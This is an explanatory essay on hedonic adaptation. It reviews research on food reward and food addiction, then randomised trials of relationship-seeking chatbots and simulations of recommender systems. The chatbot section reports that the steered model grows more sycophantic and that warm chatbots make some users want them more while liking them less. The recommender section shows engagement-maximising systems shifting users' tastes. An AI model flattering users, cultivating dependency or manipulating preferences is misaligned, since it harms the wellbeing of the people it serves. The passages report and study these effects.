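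A biscuit might be the human version of the giant egg. Fruit is sweet and nuts are fatty, but natural foods rarely contain a lot of both sugar and fat, as Darcey, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*. The comparison is limited because most people do have an upper limit for sweetness, as the sugar tests showed, and because Tinbergen measured pecking and sitting, which are closer to wanting than to liking. The birds also preferred the exaggerated models without first having tired of the natural ones. A supernormal stimulus can therefore explain why people choose the biscuit over the apple, but not why they would need a sweeter biscuit next year, which would also require their baseline to rise.

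### Hyperpalatable or ultra-processed?

Two terms for modern food are often treated as the same. Hyperpalatable food combines ingredients in a way that makes it unusually rewarding to eat. In 2019 Tera Fazzino, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, and her colleagues proposed a definition with numbers. A food qualifies if it meets any of these conditions:

- more than 25 per cent of its calories come from fat, and sodium makes up at least 0.3 per cent of its weight
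- more than 20 per cent of its calories come from fat and more than 20 per cent from sugar
- more than 40 per cent of its calories come from carbohydrate, and sodium makes up at least 0.2 per cent of its weight

For example, a 30-gram bag of crisps with 160 kilocalories, 10 grams of fat and 0.15 grams of sodium would meet the first condition. Fat has 9 kilocalories per gram, so it supplies 56 per cent of the calories, and sodium makes up 0.5 per cent of the weight.

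Ultra-processed food is a category in NOVA, a system that sorts food by how and why people process it. Klatt (2026), in *Paracelsus Weeps*, a critique by a dietitian, explains its four groups using corn. Plain corn is in the first group and salt, a culinary ingredient, in the second. Salted corn chips are in the third. Cheesy corn chips with artificial flavouring and a preservative are in the fourth, the ultra-processed group. The table sorts Klatt's examples by both definitions, assuming typical recipes:

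| | Ultra-processed | Not ultra-processed |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperpalatable | Cheesy corn chips with flavouring and preservative | Plain salted crisps, ice cream without additives |
| Not hyperpalatable | Unsweetened almond milk, low-calorie protein shake | Plain corn, pasta made only from chickpeas |

If liking drives people to overeat, hyperpalatability (the rows of the table) should matter more than ultra-processing (the columns). Journalists easily confuse the two. Ong (2026), in *What Big Food really doesn’t want you to know about ultra-processed snacks*, reports that ultra-processed foods make up 55 per cent of the American diet and 67 per cent of teenagers' diets, but describes them as highly sugary, salty, savoury, creamy or crunchy, which is closer to what hyperpalatable means.

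### Rats with a cafeteria diet

The most influential experiment linking highly processed food to drugs used the same method as the cocaine studies. Johnson and Kenny (2010), in *Dopamine D2 receptors in addiction-like reward dysfunction and compulsive eating*, gave rats a "cafeteria" diet of rich foods that people eat. For 40 days, eleven rats could eat it for 18 to 23 hours a day, eleven for one hour a day, and nine not at all. Every rat also had ordinary chow. The researchers tracked each rat's self-stimulation threshold, which rises when the reward system becomes less responsive.

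The rats with long access ate almost twice as many calories as the others and became obese, and their thresholds rose steadily. The one-hour rats ate about two-thirds of their daily calories in that hour, but ate less chow to compensate, and their thresholds did not rise. After the cafeteria food was taken away, the long-access rats ate very little chow, and their thresholds stayed high for at least two weeks.

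These findings resemble those for cocaine, except that the rats did not escalate their intake. Their consumption of the cafeteria diet tended to fall over the 40 days, and Johnson and Kenny suggest that the rats may have grown tolerant to its taste. If so, fading pleasure led these rats to eat less. Fullness also soon limits how much a rat can eat to make up for lost pleasure, but it does not limit how much cocaine a rat can inject.

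Thresholds might also rise in obese rats partly because the body is signalling that it has enough energy. Johnson and Kenny cite earlier work in which researchers fed rats through a stomach tube until they had gained about 200 grams. Those rats worked less for the current until their weight returned to normal, although the extra food had bypassed their tongues. This signal can't be the only reason, because in another experiment rats with fewer dopamine D2 receptors developed higher thresholds on the cafeteria diet than normal rats of similar weight.

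The researchers next tested whether rats would eat despite a warning. They taught some rats that a light signalled a shock to the feet, then turned on the light, without any shock, during a half-hour session with the cafeteria food. Rats that had previously eaten only chow, or had rich food for an hour a day, ate much less when the light was on. Rats used to long access ate as much as before, which Johnson and Kenny compare to compulsive drug use. But the long-access rats had already been eating less than the others in these sessions, so they had less to cut. They also ignored only a signal of a shock, whereas some of the mice working for light put up with the shock itself.

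Using a virus to reduce D2 receptors in part of the striatum made rats ignore the warning after only two weeks of long access. Yet these rats neither ate nor weighed more than rats with normal receptors on the same diet. As in the cocaine experiments, how much an animal consumes is a poor guide to how compulsive it is. *Dopamine Signaling in reward-related behaviors* reports that mice bred without any D2 receptors are lean, which further complicates the receptor's role.

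Other experiments fit poorly with the idea that craving for food grows with obesity. *Gut microbes and food reward* reports that rats on a high-fat diet pressed a lever for food less than lean rats did, and that obese mice had a weaker preference for tasty food. Both wanting and liking seem to have declined in these animals, whereas in Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, wanting grows.

### Five hundred kilocalories a day

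In people, the link between ultra-processed food and obesity is consistent but hard to interpret. *Ultra-Processed Foods Controversy* notes that people who eat a lot of ultra-processed food may also smoke more, exercise less and have lower incomes. Klatt adds that most of the surveys ask how often people eat a food such as corn chips but not which ingredients it contains, so researchers have to guess whether it was ultra-processed.

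Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, avoided these problems by controlling everything their participants ate. Twenty adults lived in a hospital research unit for four weeks. They ate ultra-processed food for two weeks and unprocessed food for two weeks, in random order, and could eat as much as they liked. The researchers offered them twice the energy they needed and matched the two menus for calories, sugar, fat, salt, fibre and overall energy density.

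On the ultra-processed diet, people ate 508 more kilocalories a day than on the unprocessed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks. They lost the same amount on the unprocessed diet. The extra energy came from carbohydrate and fat, with no increase in protein.

People in the trial did not rate either diet as reliably more pleasant, though they should have enjoyed the ultra-processed food more if it were a supernormal stimulus for taste. The average ratings differed by 4.8 points on a 100-point scale, with a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way, so the trial could have missed a modest difference but probably not a large one. Ratings of hunger, fullness and satisfaction were also similar, after allowing for how much people had eaten.

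Most of the extra eating therefore probably had a cause other than greater liking. People ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 17 kilocalories a minute, perhaps because the food was softer and easier to swallow. Fullness takes time to register, so a fast eater can consume more before feeling full. The meals were also matched for energy density only when drinks were counted. Hall and colleagues had to dissolve fibre supplements in drinks to match the fibre in the unprocessed meals, and without the drinks, the ultra-processed food contained about 85 per cent more energy per gram. The ultra-processed menu also contained slightly less protein, and people may have kept eating to make up for it, which might explain up to half of the extra energy.

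People showed no sign of escalation over the two weeks. On the ultra-processed diet, their daily intake fell by about 25 kilocalories each day, or about 330 over the two weeks, though in the second week they still ate 459 kilocalories a day more than in the second week of the unprocessed diet. They may have tired of the menu, which repeated after seven days, or their bodies may have begun to compensate for the extra energy. On the unprocessed diet, their intake hardly changed.

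On the one day a week when participants ate a separate fixed menu while researchers measured their energy use in a sealed chamber, they ate almost exactly the same amount on both diets. The effect evidently depends on which ultra-processed foods people get, as we would expect if texture and energy density matter more than additives.

People in the trial lost weight on the unprocessed diet, so part of the difference in intake between the two diets came from eating less than they needed on that diet. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* later re-analysed the data and attributed the lower intake to a "nutritional intelligence" that guides people's choices among unprocessed foods. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis* used the same meals to argue that people respond to the calories in energy-rich food, which counts against the idea that they overeat it without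 any check.

A longer trial found a smaller difference. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* describes the UPDATE trial, in which 55 people with overweight or obesity spent eight weeks on a minimally processed diet and eight weeks on an ultra-processed one, both following British healthy-eating guidelines. They lost about 2 per cent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1 per cent on the ultra-processed diet. We would not expect people to lose weight on the ultra-processed diet if ultra-processing alone made them eat more and more.

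### Milkshakes in the scanner

In 2012, Kyle Burger and Eric Stice used brain scans of 151 adolescents of healthy weight to test whether rich food dulls the human reward system, as it raised reward thresholds in rats. Those who often ate ice cream had a weaker response in the striatum, a reward area, when they tasted an ice-cream milkshake. Neither their body fat nor how often they ate other rich foods predicted the response. This looks more like getting used to a particular food, as in sensory-specific satiety, than a general loss of reward. But the researchers scanned each person only once, so people with a weaker response may have eaten more ice cream to begin with.

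Repeated scans can help establish whether a weaker brain response to food comes before or after weight gain. *Summary Document Research on RDS Anti-addiction Modeling* reprints the abstract of a study that followed women for six months. In those who gained weight, the striatum's response to tasty food fell relative to those whose weight stayed the same. But the weight-gain group had only eight women, according to *The Use of Functional MRI to Study Appetite Control in the CNS*. *Brain reward responses to food stimuli among female monozygotic twins* compared identical twins, who share their genes, and found no significant difference between heavier and leaner twins in the main analysis of their brain responses to chocolate milk.

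The best evidence on cause comes from a randomised trial that Sharmili Edwin Thanarajah and colleagues published in 2023. For eight weeks, people of normal weight ate either a sweet, fatty snack or a low-fat, low-sugar one every day in addition to their usual food. Those who ate the rich snack came to like low-fat food less, and their brains responded more strongly to a milkshake, even though they gained no more weight than the others. The change in liking resembles a shifted baseline, because the plainer food now compared badly with what they were used to. The stronger brain response looks more like sensitisation than tolerance. If ice cream had dulled the response of the adolescents in Burger and Stice's study, we would expect the rich snack to have weakened the response in this trial too.

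Liking for a food can fall within minutes while the brain's response to its cues grows. In *Correlates of neural adaptation to food cues and taste*, adolescents repeatedly tasted a milkshake. Their ratings of liking and wanting fell, while the response to a cue for the milkshake grew in the caudate, part of the striatum. A researcher could therefore use the same session to support a theory of fading pleasure or one of growing motivation, depending on which measurement they chose.

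These scans track blood flow, which is only indirectly related to dopamine. In a 2025 journal paper, Darcey and colleagues measured dopamine more directly in 50 adults. They injected a tracer that competes with dopamine for receptors, so it binds less when dopamine is released. Each person had one scan after fasting overnight and another starting half an hour after they began drinking a 418-kilocalorie milkshake. On average, binding did not change, and people's responses were not reliably related to their body fat.

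Stimulant drugs reduce the tracer's binding by 10 to 20 per cent, so the study should have detected an average response of that size. Nicotine reduces it by only about 5 per cent, and some studies have found no effect. The result is good evidence that a milkshake does not act on dopamine like amphetamine, but it can't rule out a response like the one to nicotine. Darcey and colleagues also excluded people with eating disorders or addictions. Participants whose dopamine rose found the milkshake more pleasant and wanted more of it than those whose dopamine did not, but neither rating was significantly related to the size of the response across the whole group.

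### The Yale Food Addiction Scale

Average responses matter less if only a minority of people are vulnerable. In 2009, the psychologist Ashley Gearhardt and her colleagues at Yale introduced a questionnaire to identify them. A revised version from 2016 applies the eleven DSM-5 criteria for drug and alcohol disorders to food. A person who reports at least two symptoms and significant distress or impairment meets its threshold for food addiction.

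Two of the questions closely match the escalation argument: whether the same amount of food has become less enjoyable, and whether the person needs to eat more and more to get the feeling they want. But neither is required to meet the threshold, so someone who eats the same large packet of biscuits every night could meet it, like the gamer who never increased his hours.

Darcey and colleagues cite a review that puts the prevalence of food addiction at 14 per cent among adults outside clinics. Gearhardt and colleagues reported in 2023 that the figure for children was about 12 per cent. A 2014 meta-analysis by Kirrilly Pursey and colleagues put the prevalence at about 11 per cent among people of healthy weight, 25 per cent among people with overweight or obesity, and 58 per cent among people with disordered eating. Most people with overweight or obesity therefore do not meet the threshold for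 food addiction, and some people of healthy weight do.

These figures are based on questionnaire answers, since neither diagnostic manual recognises food addiction. The high rate among people with disordered eating also makes it unclear whether the scale identifies a new condition or mostly detects binge eating disorder, which DSM-5 already includes.

### A substance or a behaviour?

In 2022, Gearhardt and the neuroscientist Alexandra DiFeliceantonio argued that highly processed foods are addictive, using the tests that the US Surgeon General had applied to tobacco in 1988. They argued that these foods, like cigarettes, cause compulsive use, affect mood through the brain and reinforce their own consumption, and added that they trigger strong cravings. Supporters also point to shared biology. *Food addiction as a new piece of the obesity framework* reviews evidence that both drugs and rewarding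 food raise dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. That overlap is weak evidence by itself, because the reward system presumably evolved to respond to things like food, and drugs act on the same system.

Hisham Ziauddeen and Paul Fletcher, of the University of Cambridge, objected in 2013 that nobody had identified what in food is addictive. All alcoholic drinks contain ethanol, but pizza and chocolate share no such ingredient. They also argued that researchers had relied too much on brain scans with inconsistent results, and on rats whose bingeing depended on how the experimenters had restricted their food. They added that obesity has many causes, so an addiction model could fit at most some people with obesity.

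Gearhardt and DiFeliceantonio reply that the Surgeon General did not need to know exactly how much nicotine makes a cigarette addictive before calling tobacco addictive. Refined carbohydrates and fats could act like nicotine when the body absorbs them quickly and in large amounts. The tobacco comparison answers the demand for a precise threshold better than the demand for a single ingredient, because scientists knew that nicotine was the main drug in tobacco.

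In 2014 the German psychiatrist Johannes Hebebrand and his colleagues proposed a compromise, accepting that some people eat in an addictive way but calling it "eating addiction", a behavioural disorder like compulsive gambling. If particular foods are addictive, recipes and marketing are obvious targets for regulation, and avoiding those foods should help. But if people become addicted to eating itself, someone who gives up shop-bought biscuits may start bingeing on home-made flapjacks.

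The evidence so far supports Hebebrand's view slightly more. Hall's participants overate food they did not rate as more pleasant, and a milkshake caused no detectable dopamine release on average. But neither study recruited people who feel unable to control their eating. A trial in which such people avoid only highly processed food would test the disagreement more directly.

### Courts and a federal definition

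American courts have been less receptive to claims that food is addictive than to similar claims about apps. Bryce Martinez, who developed type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease by age 16, sued Kraft Heinz, Coca-Cola, Nestlé and eight other companies in 2024, accusing them of designing addictive products and marketing them to children. Zimmerman (2026), in *Food giants defeat lawsuit calling ultraprocessed products addictive*, reports that a federal court permanently dismissed the case because he could not show that the companies' products had caused his illnesses. The court dismissed the case over causation, so its decision does not settle whether the food is addictive. His lawyers plan to appeal, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Lawyers seek revival of failed UPF lawsuit against Big Food*.

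San Francisco is also suing food companies and has kept its case in state court (O'Brien, 2026, *Judge denies San Francisco's $83K request in UPF suit*). The city claims that the products are a public nuisance, which may be easier to prove than Martinez's claim because the city does not have to trace one teenager's diabetes to particular brands.

Gearhardt supports such lawsuits in *Like Meta, We Should Be Suing Ultra-Processed Food Companies* (Gearhardt, 2026), drawing on research by Laura Schmidt, a professor of health policy, into the tobacco companies that bought Kraft and General Foods from the 1980s onwards. Some flavour additives from cigarettes ended up in children's sweetened drinks. This is evidence that the companies used what they knew about making products appealing, but not that children tired of the earlier drinks and needed stronger ones.

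On 2 December 2026 the US government published its first draft definition of ultra-processed food. Any product with certified food colours or non-nutritive sweeteners would automatically count as ultra-processed (Zimmerman, 2026, *Trump admin releases first federal definition of ultraprocessed foods*). Products with chemical preservatives, or with ingredients that modify flavour or texture, may also count, with some exemptions. The public has 30 days to comment, and the definition could later affect front-of-packet labels.

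Defining highly processed food by its additives may do little to make food less rewarding. Klatt expects companies could remove additives from many sugary drinks and packaged snacks without changing most of what makes them unhealthy. A biscuit maker could replace an artificial dye with beetroot juice and keep all the sugar and fat.

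## A chatbot tuned to be liked, tested over four weeks

Researchers can change a chatbot's manner while leaving most of its other abilities alone, which makes it easier to test whether that manner makes people want more of it. This is harder with food, because a biscuit differs from an apple in sweetness, fat, texture and packaging. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave 2,028 UK adults chatbots of varying friendliness and measured liking and wanting separately over four weeks. A third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

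### Turning friendliness up and down

A language model converts text into lists of numbers and transforms them in many layers before it produces the next word. A steering vector is an extra list of numbers that researchers add at one layer to push the output in a chosen direction. To make theirs, Kirk and colleagues collected thousands of pairs of replies, with both replies in a pair answering the same message. One was "relationship-seeking", with features such as jokes, expressions of emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user. The other was formal and distant. They then trained a vector that made the relationship-seeking replies more likely when added and less likely when subtracted.

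Multiplying the vector by a larger or smaller number changes the strength of the effect. The trial used five strengths, from −1 (the coldest) to +1 (the warmest). At 0, the model, Llama 3.1 70B, behaved normally. Across this range, its scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within 5 per cent of normal.

A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler than steering the model, but users can override instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

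Stronger settings of the vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with whatever the user said, so people may have been reacting to the agreement as well as the warmth.

Each person was randomly assigned a strength, a topic (their own lives or UK policy), and a chatbot with or without access to earlier conversations. They talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday, and after each conversation rated how likeable, engaging and helpful it was from 0 to 100. On Fridays they also answered questions about attachment. Of those who had at least one conversation, 91 per cent finished the month. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions about a month later.

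### Eleven points, then four

In the first conversation, people with the two relationship-seeking versions rated the chatbot 11 points more engaging than people with the two relationship-avoiding versions did. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. The relationship-seeking versions were no more helpful than the others, and ratings of helpfulness stayed much the same all month.

Fading pleasure accounted for less than half of the narrowing. Scores for the relationship-seeking versions fell 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month, while scores for the relationship-avoiding versions rose 0.19 points a session. People seem to have come to like the colder chatbots more as they got used to them, as happened with the unfamiliar yogurt.

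Premise 1 of the escalation argument, that liking for a constant stimulus falls, therefore holds for the friendly chatbot, but only barely. Even if the decline continued at the same rate, the rating would take more than a year of weekday conversations to drop by 50 points. Some pleasures fade much faster. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) cites one experiment in which enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it, and another in which enjoyment of a painting fell by 12 points after three short looks. The chatbot's manner may be constant, but the conversation is different every day, which probably slows adaptation.

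The appeal of emotional topics faded more completely. At first, people who discussed their own lives found the chatbot 3.9 points more likeable and 2.6 points more engaging than people who discussed policy. Both advantages shrank by about 0.2 points a session and were gone by the end of the month. The emotional conversations also came to seem less helpful. Participants rated their mood before and after each of these conversations. The relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot improved mood slightly more than the others, but this benefit also shrank.

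### Sadness when the conversations end

Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by separation distress, or how sad people felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over. It averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across the whole trial, and slightly faster with warmer versions, while people's sense that the chatbot understood them declined.

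Most of the rise in distress came in the last week. On earlier Fridays people knew they would talk to the chatbot again on Monday, but on the last one they were about to lose it for good. Their answers may reflect the size of the loss rather than a desire that had been growing all month. Sadness at an ending is also not quite the same as wanting, and is closer to what the partner feels in Solomon and Corbit's example when the telephone interrupts the couple. Solomon and Corbit's opponent-process theory would predict both the fading pleasure and the growing sadness.

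People's answers about the future are better evidence of wanting. At the end of the month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions rated themselves 5.8 points out of 100 more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers at the start. Discussing emotional topics raised the rating by 7.5 points. In the single-conversation study, neither difference was reliable a month later. These ratings measure only intentions, which people often fail to act on.

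The researchers also tried to measure attachment through behaviour. They told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took time and earned no extra pay. In the four-week trial, 44 per cent did so. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice those in the single-conversation study, which implies a rate of roughly 28 per cent there. Some of these goodbyes were probably politeness. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the gap. People with the coldest version also said goodbye fairly often, and 16 per cent of them felt more negative about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent of people with the other versions.

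### Wanting more and liking less

Averages can hide people who respond differently, so Kirk and colleagues also worked out whether each person's liking and separation distress rose or fell over the month:

| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The paper describes the 23.0 per cent of people whose liking fell while their distress rose as showing signals of dependency, but the table records only the direction of each trend, not its size. Distress rose in 68.2 per cent of people and liking fell in 41.1 per cent. If the two changes were unrelated, we would expect 28 per cent of people to show both. The actual figure is lower, so liking and wanting tended to move together, as they usually do.

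The comparison between versions is more informative, because it was randomised. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person ended up wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. When the researchers compared people who discussed their own lives with a relationship-seeking version and people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one, the figure was one in 11. A friendly manner can therefore make a minority of users want a chatbot more while liking it less. But falling enjoyment and some sadness are much less serious than the lasting impairment that a diagnosis of gaming disorder requires.

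### The warmest version was not the favourite

People liked the chatbot most at a strength of 0.5 and liked the warmest version less. Attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at about the same strength. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern, which matches the Wundt curve, to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. They suggest that too much emotion or too many claims of personal experience may put people off. The result counts against premise 3, that a stronger stimulus restores pleasure, because somebody who has tired of a moderately friendly chatbot would probably not enjoy a much warmer one more.

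The results suggest that the peak fell, if it moved at all, rather than rising as people got used to the stimulus, as it might with sweetness. Suppose a chatbot of strength *s* has an appeal of 8*s* − 8*s*² in the first week, which is highest at *s* = 0.5. If warmth then loses half its value, the appeal becomes 4*s* − 8*s*² and the peak drops to 0.25, so a user who could adjust the friendliness would turn it down. The results are only a weak test of whether the peak moved, because Kirk and colleagues' statistical model assumes that the effect of time changes linearly from the coldest version to the warmest.

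The trial could not show whether people escalate, because each person was assigned one strength for the whole month and the schedule fixed how often they talked to the chatbot. Researchers could test this by letting people choose a new strength every week and talk for as long as they liked. They could also test whether people who have tired of one strength enjoy a higher one more.

Kirk and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could use the weekends to test premise 4, that a pause is not a remedy. If two days off restore some of the chatbot's appeal, Monday's ratings should be higher than the previous Thursday's.

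### What longer use does to people

After four weeks, emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) and social health (loneliness and connection to others) did not differ between people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot and those who used the relationship-avoiding versions. The margin of error for emotional health was ±0.05 standard deviations, so the trial would have detected even a small benefit.

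People who discussed their own lives ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people who had only a single conversation, but the policy group was better off than that group. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time people could have spent on something better.

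A larger trial in France did find harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked some participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the others. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial involved 12,365 people, and that the AI group ate more meals alone and saw less of their friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant. Fréget suggested that some conversations may prolong brooding and leave people less inclined to go out.

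Kirk and colleagues mainly compared friendlier chatbots with colder ones, and that comparison would not reveal any harm that all chatbots cause. The French trial compared daily AI conversations with ordinary life. The results still conflict, though, because the British participants who discussed their own lives for a month were no worse off than those who had one conversation. Perhaps the French participants talked for longer, or used chatbots that kept them indoors more.

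Shorter experiments have had more favourable results. Knowledge at Wharton describes research in which one 15-minute conversation with an empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and a week of daily conversations also helped. A benefit that appears within a week and is gone after a month would fit adaptation. However, the experiments used different chatbots, and people may feel less lonely just after a conversation without becoming less lonely overall.

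What people would otherwise be doing also matters. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people either chatted with Replika, a companion chatbot, or played word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot when the researchers checked four weeks later. In another experiment, described by 404 Media, new students texted either a fellow student or a chatbot instructed to be a supportive friend. Both groups sent eight to ten messages a day, but only those who texted another student became less lonely.

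In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people, who talked to a chatbot by text or voice. By the end, heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a 12-month survey of more than 2,000 adults, found some evidence that people who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated, and that people who felt less connected to others later used chatbots more. With a broader measure of social connection, only the second pattern appeared.

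None of these trials lasted long enough to show whether use keeps growing. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional characters and other personas, and a second survey of 439 of them about a year later. About a quarter of the 439 had stopped using it. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number who described them partly as companions rose from 173 to 217, but the share who described a romantic or intimate partner hardly changed. Relationships with chatbots seem to have deepened modestly for some users and ended for others, although nearly two-thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did.

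Zhang and colleagues also found lower well-being among people whose chatbot use stayed heavy, apparently because they spent less time with other people in person. The estimated effect through reduced in-person time was tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers measured chatbot use and time with other people in the same survey, so they could not tell which had changed first.

In interviews, people have described use that grew, shrank or ended. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) includes someone who created a character to help with a new healthcare job and gradually began talking to it about other things. Another participant's conversations became less frequent and less sexual after marriage. A third no longer needed a persona to work through problems. People can lose interest in a chatbot because they no longer need it, even if they haven't adapted to it.

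### Training on first impressions

Developers commonly train chatbots on people's preferences, for example by asking which of two replies is better and adjusting the model to produce more like it. Kirk and colleagues point out that these preferences usually come from single interactions. The people giving them are like participants on the first day, when the advantage of friendliness was 11 points. The advantage averaged 7.4 points over the month, so a first impression overstated it by about half.

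This can lead a developer to choose the wrong version. Suppose a plainer chatbot is more useful, and its usefulness is worth a steady 6 points. The friendly version scores 5 points higher on the first day but 2 points lower by the twentieth conversation. It still comes out slightly ahead over the whole month, so the right choice depends on how long people will keep using the product.

Collecting ratings after several weeks would correct this error. A developer could instead train the model on how often people come back, which is easier to measure. But return visits reflect wanting as well as liking, so training on them would reward a chatbot that people seek out more even if they enjoy it less.

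There is some evidence that developers are making chatbots more relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that this trait rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. They think training on short-term preferences may partly explain the rise, but developers may also have had other reasons to make their models friendlier. The typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as the trial's chatbot at a strength of 0.28. A developer who cared only about ratings would therefore have had a reason to make its chatbot friendlier, but only up to a strength of about 0.5.

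### Recommendations that change people's tastes

A recommender system, which chooses someone's next video or song, can also change what that person likes. Curmei and colleagues simulated this with a simple model in which lists of numbers represent the user's tastes and each item's content. The closer the two match, the higher the user rates the item, and engagement is defined as the average rating. One version models mere exposure by moving the user's tastes a fixed fraction of the way towards each item shown.

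Suppose a user starts with a taste of 1 for jazz and 0 for sport. A jazz clip has a jazz content of 1, a sports clip has a sport content of 2, and the user's rating is taste multiplied by content. After each clip, the user's tastes move a tenth of the way towards that clip's content. Ten jazz clips get a rating of 1 each, or 10 in total. The first four sports clips get 0, 0.4, 0.76 and 1.08, and all ten get about 14 in total. A system that maximises total ratings would therefore choose sport, even though the user would have rated every sports clip 0 with their original tastes.

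That may not be bad, since people can be glad to have discovered sport. But the engagement score would be the same for someone who was glad and someone who regretted the lost time. Curmei and colleagues give a more elaborate example, a recommender that offers only items in the direction the user's tastes have just moved. In simulations it had higher engagement and more variety than a standard method, but it did so because it was designed to shift people's tastes, which the researchers consider undesirable. They did not model satisfaction separately, so the example shows that a good score can hide manipulation, but it does not show that the users were unhappy.

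In their model, hedonic adaptation pulls tastes back towards a fixed starting point whatever the system recommends. This protects the user by limiting how far a recommender can shift those tastes. On the hedonic treadmill, by contrast, the baseline moves, so the user needs more stimulation to feel the same pleasure.

Another version of the model, in which users compare each item with the average of their past ratings, is closer to the hedonic treadmill. Users' tastes shift towards items that are better than expected. If the system always recommends the item it predicts the user will rate highest, the user's interest grows until expectations catch up. A slight disappointment then starts a decline into complete boredom, and eventually a different kind of item restarts the cycle. This would be escalation through novelty, with the system choosing each new item. But Curmei and colleagues found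 no sign of such cycles in the psychological research they reviewed, and suggest that the model may be wrong.

They did not test their models on a real platform, and they note that audits of real recommenders have not found the strong polarisation that some theoretical models predict. The evidence is better that engagement and satisfaction can differ at a single point in time. In an audit of Twitter published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues found that users did not prefer the political posts that the platform's engagement-based algorithm selected for them. To find out whether adaptation widens the gap, a platform could ask the same users every month how much they enjoyed what they watched, and compare their answers with how long they spent watching.

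## Pauses and deprivation: scheduling pleasure for the largest total

Someone who tires of a pleasure can stop for a while instead of looking for something stronger or newer. The last premise of the escalation argument is that a pause does not restore liking, but the earlier example of macaroni once a week is evidence against it. Even a pause that restores liking may not be worthwhile, because it takes up time the person could have spent enjoying themselves, and they may miss the pleasure while it is gone. A pause is worthwhile if it increases cumulative pleasure, the sum of momentary pleasure over a period, with displeasure counted as negative.

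### Breaks that people would rather avoid

In 2008 the marketing researchers Leif Nelson and Tom Meyvis gave people a three-minute massage, with or without a 20-second break in the middle. According to PsyBlog, people expected the continuous massage to be better, but those who had the break enjoyed theirs more. People also enjoyed a looped fragment of a song more when it was interrupted. Breaks had the opposite effect on unpleasant experiences. *Commercials make TV more enjoyable*, in Maclean's, reports that people found vacuum cleaner noise worse after a break from it. If these results hold generally, it is best to break up pleasures and get unpleasant things over in one go.

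Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009), in *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, ran six studies with video. In the first, 87 students watched an episode of the sitcom *Taxi* with or without its adverts, then said whether they preferred it to another sitcom, *Happy Days*. Those who saw the adverts preferred *Taxi*, and those who didn't preferred *Happy Days*. A separate group, who had only read a description, predicted the reverse. The table gives the average ratings from all six studies:

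| Programme | Scale | With interruption | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Taxi*, compared with *Happy Days* | −5 to 5 | 0.92 | −0.90 |
| Cartoon sword fight | 1 to 7 | 5.38 | 4.47 |
| Documentary about ducks | 1 to 9 | 4.13 | 3.54 |
| Documentaries about bison and deserts | 1 to 9 | 5.20 | 4.62 |
| Sword fight again, viewers aged 35 or under | 1 to 9 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| Sword fight again, viewers aged 36 or over | 1 to 9 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
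| Dance scene that viewers tire of quickly | 1 to 9 | 5.35 | 3.41 |
| Dance scene that viewers hardly tire of | 1 to 9 | 5.15 | 5.38 |

Dull adverts might make any programme look good by comparison. To rule this out, the researchers interrupted the cartoon with an advert that people liked at least as much as the cartoon. In the duck study, everyone saw the same two adverts, either during the documentary or before and after it. The bison study had no adverts. Some students watched two three-minute documentaries one after the other, while the rest watched the first half of each and then the second half of each. Both groups saw the same six minutes of footage.

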